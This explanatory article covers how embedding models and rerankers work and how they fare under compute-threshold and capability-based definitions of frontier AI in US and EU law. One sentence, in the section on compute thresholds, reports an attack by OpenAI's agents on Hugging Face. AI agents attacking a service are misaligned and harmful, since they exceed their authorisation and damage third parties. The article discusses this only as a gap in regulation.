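# Whether rerankers, embedding models and other small specialised models count as frontier AI, and how "frontier" should be defined

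## What rerankers and embedding models do, and what people mean by "frontier"

Search systems use AI models called embedding models and rerankers to find and rank documents. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A reranker takes a query and one candidate document together and scores how relevant the document is. Both are used in web search, shopping recommendations and chatbots that look things up before they answer. Neither generates text, and most are far smaller than the models that run chatbots.

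Laws, company safety policies and advertising use "frontier" for the most advanced AI models, but people disagree about what makes a model advanced. Under some definitions, a reranker that outperforms every rival counts as frontier AI, while others clearly exclude it.

### Search in two stages

Search engines typically work in two stages. A fast method picks perhaps a hundred candidates from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate model then ranks them. In *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026) regard this as the most practical trade-off between speed and quality.

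The fast method can be plain keyword matching, but that misses documents that share no words with the query. An embedding model can find them. The search engine's operator runs every document through the model once, ahead of time, and stores the resulting vectors (ordered lists of numbers). When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the system finds the nearest stored vectors. The model never processes the query and a document together. Engineers call this design a bi-encoder.

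Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is a recent example of an embedding model. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *EmbeddingGemma 2*. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of 512 numbers for each token, taking account of all the other tokens. It then averages these lists and converts the average into 768 numbers, whether the text is a single word or a long page.

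"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, which for two vectors x and y is

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on the angle between the vectors. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

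Suppose a pet shop's website holds three documents, and its embedding model represents each text with only two numbers. A customer types "Can dogs eat grapes?", and the model turns the question into the vector (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Document | Vector | Length | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Dogs can eat apples, and most enjoy them." | (3, 4) | 5 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
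| B: "Keep grapes away from pets: a few can cause kidney failure." | (5, 12) | 13 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| C: "The shop closes at six on Sundays." | (3, −4) | 5 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

B has the largest dot product only because its vector is long, and dividing by the lengths corrects for that. The system keeps the two best candidates, A and B, and drops C.

A now ranks first, although it does not answer the question. Its vector is close to the query's because both texts are about what dogs can eat, and a single vector per text can hold little detail, such as the fact that the customer asked about grapes. The reranker then takes the query and A as one input, and the query and B as another, so it can compare the texts in each pair word by word. It might score A at 0.10 and B at 0.93, so the customer would see the warning first.

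Engineers call a model that reads both texts at once a cross-encoder. It must run once for each candidate document, which takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), which compared 22 models on patent search, reranked the best 100 candidates for each query. That takes a hundred runs of the reranker per query, while the embedding search needs one vector lookup. Reranking a whole collection of a million documents would take a million runs per query, so operators rerank only the top results of an earlier search. The search system for British clinical guidelines in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) also reranks only the top passages. The documentation for *bge-reranker-base*, a model from the Beijing institute BAAI, suggests retrieving 100 documents and reranking them to get a final three.

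A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. If the pet shop's system had kept one candidate instead of two, it would have dropped the warning about grapes before the reranker ran, and even a better reranker could not have recovered it.

### What comes out

An embedding model outputs a vector, and a reranker outputs a single number for each document. The raw score from BAAI's reranker has no fixed range, and only the order of the scores matters. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says in its documentation that its Rerank 5 models give a calibrated score between 0 and 1. A developer can then set a cut-off and have the system reply "I don't know" when no document reaches it.

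Some rerankers get their number in a roundabout way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe a family of embedding models and rerankers from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen3 reranker is a language model, the kind of model that produces text by predicting the next token. The system gives it an instruction, the query and the document, and frames the task as a yes-or-no question about whether the document fits. It then reads off how strongly the model favours each answer as its next word:

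score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the raw values that the model assigns to the two words. If the values are equal, the score is 0.5, and if "yes" is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88. The system uses only these two values, so the model generates no text.

In many products, the documents then go to a separate language model, which writes an answer from the relevant passages. Developers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation. *Improve the relevance of query responses with a reranker model*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends a reranker partly to reduce cost, since the larger model has less text to process when it receives fewer, better passages.

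### How large these models are, and where they come from

People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) uses this number as a rough guide to running cost, because larger models generally need more memory and take longer to run.

Embedding models can be very small. The thirteen in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) have between 11.7 million and 560 million parameters. IBM's range, described in *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), includes an embedding model with 47 million parameters and a reranker with 149 million. Cohere says the fast version of Rerank 5 has about 500 million and the better version about two billion. The Qwen3 models come in three sizes, the largest with eight billion parameters.

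Eight billion parameters is near the top of the usual range, but some models are now larger. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* family includes embedding models with 270 million, 600 million and 27 billion parameters. When the largest took first place on a leading ranking of embedding models in spring 2026, the next two had 11.8 billion and 7.5 billion, according to the table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*. If "small" means up to about ten billion parameters, only one of those three was small.

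Many recent rerankers and embedding models began as language models. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks; large language models are the best-known kind. Fine-tuning adapts a model by training it further on narrower data. Alibaba fine-tuned its embedding models and rerankers from Qwen3 language models, and Google adapted EmbeddingGemma 2 from one of its Gemma 4 language models. This route did not exist ten years ago, and until a few years ago most developers started from BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model that processes text but does not generate it.

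For an embedding model, the further training works on examples that pair a query q with a relevant document d⁺ and a number of irrelevant ones. In simplified form, both the Alibaba and the Google teams train the model to reduce

loss = −log( e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(s(q, d)/τ) )

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the relevant document and all the irrelevant ones, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the differences. The loss falls when the relevant document's vector moves towards the query's and the others move away. The finished embedding model keeps most of the layers of a language model and has no way of writing a sentence.

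Larger models also help make the training data. Alibaba had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters write about 150 million pairs of texts for the first round of training. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly by distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, in this case the vectors from Gemini Embedding 2.

Given this ancestry, people sometimes stretch the label "foundation model" to cover rerankers. Cohere advertised its Rerank 4.0 as a "foundational model for ranking", although it only does ranking. Amazon's documentation distinguishes the reranker from the foundation model that writes the response.

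### Hosted and downloadable models

People access these models in two ways. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and customers pay by the amount of text they send it over the internet. With a downloadable model, anyone can copy the weights (the file of trained parameters) and run the model on their own machines.

OpenAI hosts its embedding models. Its *Vector embeddings* lists text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per text, and text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072. One dollar pays for embedding roughly 62,500 pages with the smaller model. Cohere sells access to its rerankers. Amazon's cloud customers can choose between Amazon's Rerank 1.0 and Cohere's Rerank 3.5, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for reranking in Amazon Bedrock*.

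The same model can be free to download and also sold as a hosted service. BAAI gives away the weights of bge-reranker-base, and the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about four million downloads in a month. The internet company Cloudflare runs the same reranker for paying customers and lists a price of $0.0031 per million input tokens on its *bge-reranker-base* page. At that rate, reranking a hundred candidates of 512 tokens each costs about a sixtieth of a cent. Microsoft also released the weights of the largest Harrier model, but that model's Hugging Face page showed no outside provider running it for customers.

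The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters for any rule. A host can see how customers use a model and cut them off, but nobody can do either once the weights are public.

### Three questions and four definitions

Microsoft's announcement of its Harrier embedding models uses "frontier" in two senses. Microsoft (2026) reported making training texts with "frontier models such as GPT-5", which is a general-purpose language model, and also placed Harrier "at the frontier of embedding quality and efficiency". Neither use is wrong, but GPT-5 and Harrier are at different frontiers. Google's team uses a third sense when it credits EmbeddingGemma 2 with a new "Pareto frontier", a term from economics. A model is on that frontier if no other model is both smaller and better.

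In the policy literature, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no single agreed definition of "frontier". It lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with risk, and on training compute, as well as the complaint that the term is hype. It then proposes that the frontier can also be the smallest model that does the job.

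Much of the argument over rerankers comes from running three questions together.

People usually judge whether a model is the best at its task by comparing it with others on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Harrier's first place was on a benchmark for embedding models.

"Frontier" can mean among the most capable models overall, which depends on breadth. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, describes frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time. The seven it lists as of May 2026 are all general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. No embedding model or reranker is on the list, however well it does in search.

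Whether a model needs the rules written for the most dangerous models depends on what harm it could do and which remedy fits. A model can do harm without being advanced. Sexton's examples of misuse outside the frontier include scams and deepfakes, and he wants different rules for those.

The three answers tend to agree for a leading chatbot, because it tops the benchmarks, can do many things, and is what legislators had in mind. Search models are a reason to treat the questions separately. OpenAI builds some of the most capable general models in the world, yet in Microsoft's comparison its larger embedding model scored below the smallest Harrier, which has 270 million parameters and is free to download. Knowing who leads in one kind of model is a poor guide to who leads in the other, and neither result settles what the law should require.

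Four definitions of a frontier model are in use, and they put different tests at the centre:

- By rank at a single task, a frontier model is one that no other model beats at the job it was made for, sometimes with an allowance for size or cost.
- By dangerous capability, it is a model with abilities that could contribute to mass casualties, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI.
- By general capability, it is a model that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day.
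- By training compute, it is a model whose developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it.

The last of these is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers in a computer. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The International AI Safety Report estimated that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. California and New York set their legal thresholds at the same number.

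## Frontier as a line in training compute

A compute threshold is a legal line set at a fixed amount of training compute. By this test, typical embedding models and rerankers are far from the frontier. Other cases are harder to classify because they depend on which compute the developer must count, and because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs grow.

### Why count operations at all

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made an early case that training compute was the most suitable measure available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. It rises with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify the figure. A training run near the legal thresholds occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, which is hard to hide from the data centre's owner.

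A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it already knows roughly how large the model will be and how much text it will be trained on. A benchmark can only be run once the model exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists as an advantage of a compute line that companies can predict whether the law will cover a model while they are still planning it. Under a vague definition, cautious firms comply when they need not and others break the law without meaning to.

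*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not yet observed in existing ones. A regulator cannot write a test for a capability that nobody has thought of, but it can ask to examine any model trained with an unusually large amount of compute.

A high compute line also exempts small developers. When California's legislators debated an earlier bill in 2024, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million, so no university laboratory would have reached that level by accident.

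Models trained with more compute are more capable on average. If two developers use the same methods, the one with ten times the compute will normally get the better model. If their methods differ, the compute totals may not show which model is better. Heim and Koessler accepted this and proposed compute only as a first filter. Crossing the line should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should decide which precautions the developer must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor convened, preferred compute to other thresholds based on the cost of development, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures.

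### Where the lines are

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order had two definitions. The first, of a "dual-use foundation model", required, among other things, at least tens of billions of parameters and strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The size requirement alone would have excluded nearly every reranker. The second was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own rules, and it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure.

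| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Line (FLOP) | What the line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 | Triggered reports to the government |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | 10^26 | A model must exceed it to count as "frontier" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Same as California |
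| EU AI Act | Enacted | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| California AB 1 | Introduced | 10^25 | Would replace the line in SB 53 |
| California SB 27 | Introduced | 10^25 | Would combine with a spending test |

The American definitions used to be more varied. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. One version of it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, which would have included later models that needed less compute. Legislators then replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the definition because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds. New York's act began with a similar cost threshold and also covered distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*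 reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording.

SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, records that legislators dropped models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition. A state department must reassess the definition every year, but for now a model must exceed 10^26 operations to qualify.

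The European line is lower and less rigid. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

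California may soon lower its threshold to the European figure of 10^25 FLOP. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it makes this change. Bauer-Kahan's official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), gives no FLOP figure. It describes the companies covered as those that train the most advanced models, with the strongest duties for those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 27, introduced at the same time, would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers can put into research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it applies to a developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier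 research and development in a year.

The lower number does not seem to come from the AI safety report that California's government published in November. The report's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), leads with state-set safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap self-improving AI systems. None of those recommendations redefines a frontier model.

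The federal Great American AI Act would keep the 10^26 threshold for training compute and block state laws on AI model development for three years. In December, the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### The sum for a search model

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

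C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 embedding model, with eight billion parameters, makes a good test, because Alibaba trained the Qwen3 language models on an enormous amount of text, about 36 trillion tokens:

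C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the European line and less than a fiftieth of the Californian one. The Qwen3 reranker of the same size is built on the same base model, so its figure is the same. The figure for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, is about a thirteenth as large.

Older rerankers took very little compute to train by frontier standards. In 2019, researchers at New York University built one on the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters. Google had trained BERT for a million steps on at most 131,000 tokens per step, or at most about 131 billion tokens in all.

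| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Below 10^25 by a factor of | Below 10^26 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embedding model, large | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 | 58 |
| Qwen3 embedding model, small | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 77 | 770 |
| Reranker on BERT (2019) | 340 million | 131 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 | 37,000 | 370,000 |

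The formula is rough and leaves out, for instance, some of the computation that relates tokens to one another in long texts. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of six to change even the closest of these results.

The gap to the European line could still close. An eight-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 FLOP if its developer trained it on about 208 trillion tokens. Alibaba doubled its training text from 18 trillion tokens to 36 trillion between one generation of Qwen and the next, and three more doublings would exceed that figure. Larger search models would need fewer tokens to cross the line. A model of 27 billion parameters, the size of Microsoft's largest Harrier, would reach 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP on 36 trillion tokens, and doubling the tokens would take it past 10^25. Its developer would then have to argue that it is not a general-purpose model, or rebut the presumption of systemic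 risk.

### What goes into the total

Nearly all of that compute went into the base language model. Turning it into an embedding model is cheap by comparison. Suppose each of the 150 million text pairs in Alibaba's first round of further training has 1,000 tokens, which is probably generous, and the model goes through them once:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^9) ≈ 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The fine-tuning used 1/240 of the base model's total training compute. If the law counted only the fine-tuning, the model would be at about 1/1,400 of the European threshold and 1/14,000 of California's. A company could then fine-tune the most powerful language model in the world for search and report only the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

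California's *SB 53* closed that gap by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. The total for the Qwen3 embedding model is again 1.7 × 10^24, since the fine-tuning adds less than half a per cent.

The clause matters more when the base model is already over the line. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a language model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP into a reranker. On a cumulative count the reranker exceeds 10^26 FLOP, though the start-up may have used a millionth of that. The start-up would not become a "frontier developer", because SB 53 applies that term only to those who themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the line. SB 1047 handled the same case by counting the fine-tuning separately. A modified version of a covered model became a new covered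 model only if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. On the estimate above, Alibaba's fine-tuning used about 4,000 times less compute than that FLOP threshold.

The EU also counts cumulatively, and its list is longer. The AI Act's preamble mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model writes. That would bring in the work of the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote Alibaba's text pairs. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the model is not learning anything, so:

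2 × (32 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^9) ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP

So producing the examples probably took more compute than training on them, but it still makes no meaningful difference to the total. Even adding all the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter model would bring the total to about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European line and less than a tenth of California's.

Counting cumulative compute is a fair way to stop developers from leaving out parts of training, but it gives every operation equal weight even though some improve a model more than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* raises this problem for models that learn to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. The extra training for one version of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and it produced a large gain in capability. If that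 ratio persists at larger scales, a developer could stay well under a compute threshold and still produce a model far more capable than legislators had in mind.

### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth by a factor of four to five a year in the compute used to train frontier models. At that rate, a fixed line that covers a handful of models when the law passes will cover many more a few years later, and they tried to estimate how many.

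Kumar and Manning started with all the compute used for AI worldwide. This total grew 3.4-fold a year in one published analysis, while the historical record of training runs implied 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into running models and research experiments.

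They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. This division has been fairly steady. In 2023, about 90% of the compute went into models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For future years, they let the largest model's share vary from 5% to 50% of the total and drew random models to fill each size band until the compute ran out. They repeated this many times to get a range of outcomes.

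| Which models count | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

In April 2025, about thirty public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Epoch AI later projected that roughly 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

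These are counts of models, and the number a regulator has to deal with could be quite different. Some Chinese models will never reach the European or American market, and image and video generators may not be general-purpose models under the EU's definition. But companies that modify someone else's model might acquire duties of their own, which would raise the number. The estimates are also probably low, because Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones.

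The forecasts also assume that developers will keep using more compute to train larger models, as they have in the past. More recent evidence makes that less certain. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If leading developers can do that, fewer models may cross the higher line than the trend suggests, and some that legislators want to cover may fall below it.

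### A line that moves with the largest run

The last row of the forecast table shows an alternative to a fixed threshold. A law could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, so the line would rise as the largest run grew. The number of models covered would stay at around fifteen a year, which an agency can plan for. In 2023, when Gemini Ultra was the largest run, the line would have been at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the total training compute of Alibaba's largest embedding model.

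David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On that figure, the moving line would now be at 10^26, the same as California's. That is almost sixty times the compute used to train the Qwen3 embedding model. Search models would cross the line only if their training compute kept pace with that of the largest models, so training small models for longer would not be enough by itself.

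For small search models, then, the moving line gives the more sensible answer, but it has drawbacks as a safety rule. A model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack this year could still do so next year, yet the rule would stop covering it once larger models had raised the line. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. A developer planning a model therefore could not be sure which side of the line it would end up on, whereas much of the appeal of counting operations was that the developer could know in advance.

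### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in August 2026 that the legal definitions have "no strong technical basis". When the Biden administration chose 10^26, no model on the market had crossed it, and none did until Grok 3 in February 2025. Nobody could therefore have observed that models above the line were more dangerous than those below it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail.

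The critics are right that the exact number is arbitrary. No known ability appears at 10^26 FLOP and is missing at 9 × 10^25. But lawmakers often draw arbitrary lines, and these can be useful. Voting ages work well enough, even though a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday. Heim and Koessler also treat the compute threshold as a first filter, which can be imprecise because later tests can clear the models that turn out to be harmless.

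This defence works better for the European law than for the Californian one. In Europe, a developer can get a harmless model removed from the category, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the line. SB 53 has no way to cover a model below the line, although its opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

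That future seems to have come quickly. The Claude models below 10^26 include some that advanced the state of the art. According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure covers all training, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the line. Even so, a law that recognises only models above 10^26 misses some of the best in the world.

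Other figures in the same disclosure show that training methods weaken the link between compute and capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is loose because the companies measure prediction on different texts, but o3's twelve-point lead is wide for a model with a weaker first stage.

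Anthropic wants to keep a compute line but lower it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He says that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute line alone. According to Bauer-Kahan's more cautious summary, it is unclear whether the attack met the threshold for a report.

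Sacks objects that 10^25 is a hundredth of what the leading models use and would burden smaller companies. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that a federal draft with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning's forecast partly supports him, since it puts twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by 2028. But the forecast is for 165 models above 10^25, which is far too few to involve most of Silicon Valley's companies. A second test based on a developer's size or spending, as in AB 1 and SB 27, can also spare small firms the heaviest duties. Given how capable models below 10^26 have become, a threshold of 10^25 with a way to exempt harmless models looks like the better choice.

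Most small search models are below both thresholds, so this dispute doesn't affect them. But a reranker built from a language model that was already above California's threshold would also be above it, because compute is counted cumulatively. Only the requirement that a frontier model also be a foundation model could exclude it. SB 53 describes a foundation model as trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A reranker that returns one relevance score per document would be hard to describe as designed for generality of output, however much compute was used to train it.

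## Frontier as general capability close to the best models

A compute threshold uses the size of a training run as a proxy for what a model can do. Other definitions compare models' abilities directly. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that performs as well as the best models of its day, or nearly as well. Most embedding models and rerankers don't qualify, whatever their scores, because they aren't general-purpose.

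### How close is close enough?

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which leading AI companies agreed to in May 2024, define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of task and "match or exceed" the most advanced models. Read literally, this covers only the best model and any that tie with it.

The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities", which put a general-purpose model in the law's systemic-risk category, in nearly the same words. The European Commission reads the definition less strictly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model has to be among the most advanced, and that threshold will rise as models improve. A developer can submit benchmark results to rebut the 10^25 presumption, but pointing to the model's safeguards won't help, because the category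 depends on what the model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, sets a lower threshold in *Our mission*. For membership purposes, it counts a general-purpose model as frontier if the model outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately included models behind the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

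*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check frontier developers' safety claims. Its definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models and systems that perform at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The paper describes this definition as similar to the Forum's, except that it includes whole systems, such as a model together with the tools it can use.

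An extra clause in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which tied the comparison to a single year. No model on the market that year had crossed 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to compare their planned models with one that nobody could test.

An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose the best model today scores 80 on a broad set of tests, and the best model a year ago scored 60. A company releases a general-purpose model that scores 65.

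| Definition | What the model must match or beat | Is the new model frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The most advanced models (80) | No, on a literal reading |
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models, as a group | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum | Every model in wide use for a year or more (60) | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues | The best performance of a year ago (60) | Yes |
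| SB 1047, May 2024 version | What a 10^26 model could have done in 2024 | Yes, if that was 65 or less |

If progress continues, a model that scores 65 in five years will be outside every definition except possibly SB 1047's. That clause set a fixed threshold based on capability instead of compute, so it would have covered more and more models as the technology improved.

### Why compare abilities?

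Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because it relates more directly to risk than computing power or research spending does. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of stand-ins tend to drift from their purpose. A capability-based definition would also include the leading Claude models that California's compute threshold misses.

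One justification for a moving bar is that people understand the newest models least. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* draws a parallel with American chemicals law, which forbids manufacturing a new chemical substance without a licence. A substance counts as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances already made in the country. By analogy, a model could stop being frontier once regulators knew it well, even if its abilities had not changed.

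Defining the frontier by closeness to the best models suits rules meant to find out what a new model can do, such as testing and audit requirements. It suits rules against a known danger much less well, because the danger remains when a better model comes out.

The range of capability that a one-year window covers also depends on how fast the field is moving. If the best score rises by 20 points a year, every general-purpose model within 20 points of the leader counts as frontier. That margin shrinks to 2 points if the best score rises by only 2 points a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, and they want any legal version of their threshold to be easy to change.

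### The generality requirement

Four of these five definitions cover only general-purpose models, and SB 1047's clause relied on benchmarks for foundation models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as a subset of general-purpose AI. It distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a model can do, from frontier status, which depends on how capable the model is compared with others of its time. An old chatbot can be general but far less capable than current models, and a chess program can beat everyone in the world without being general.

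California's SB 53 requires a foundation model to meet three conditions, one of which is that it be designed for generality of output. An embedding model made from Qwen3 arguably meets the other two, since Alibaba trained the base model on broad data and developers can use the vectors for many purposes. The output condition is the obstacle. The embedding model can represent text on any subject, so its input is general, but it always produces a list of numbers, whereas the original Qwen3 language model can produce a poem or a computer program.

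The EU's test is more detailed and leaves more room for argument. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The European Commission decided it could not feasibly list all the relevant abilities, so it uses a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

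The figure of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission's preliminary version set the figure at 10^22 and had no condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Even the higher figure covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models that used this much compute, and another 126 that might have.

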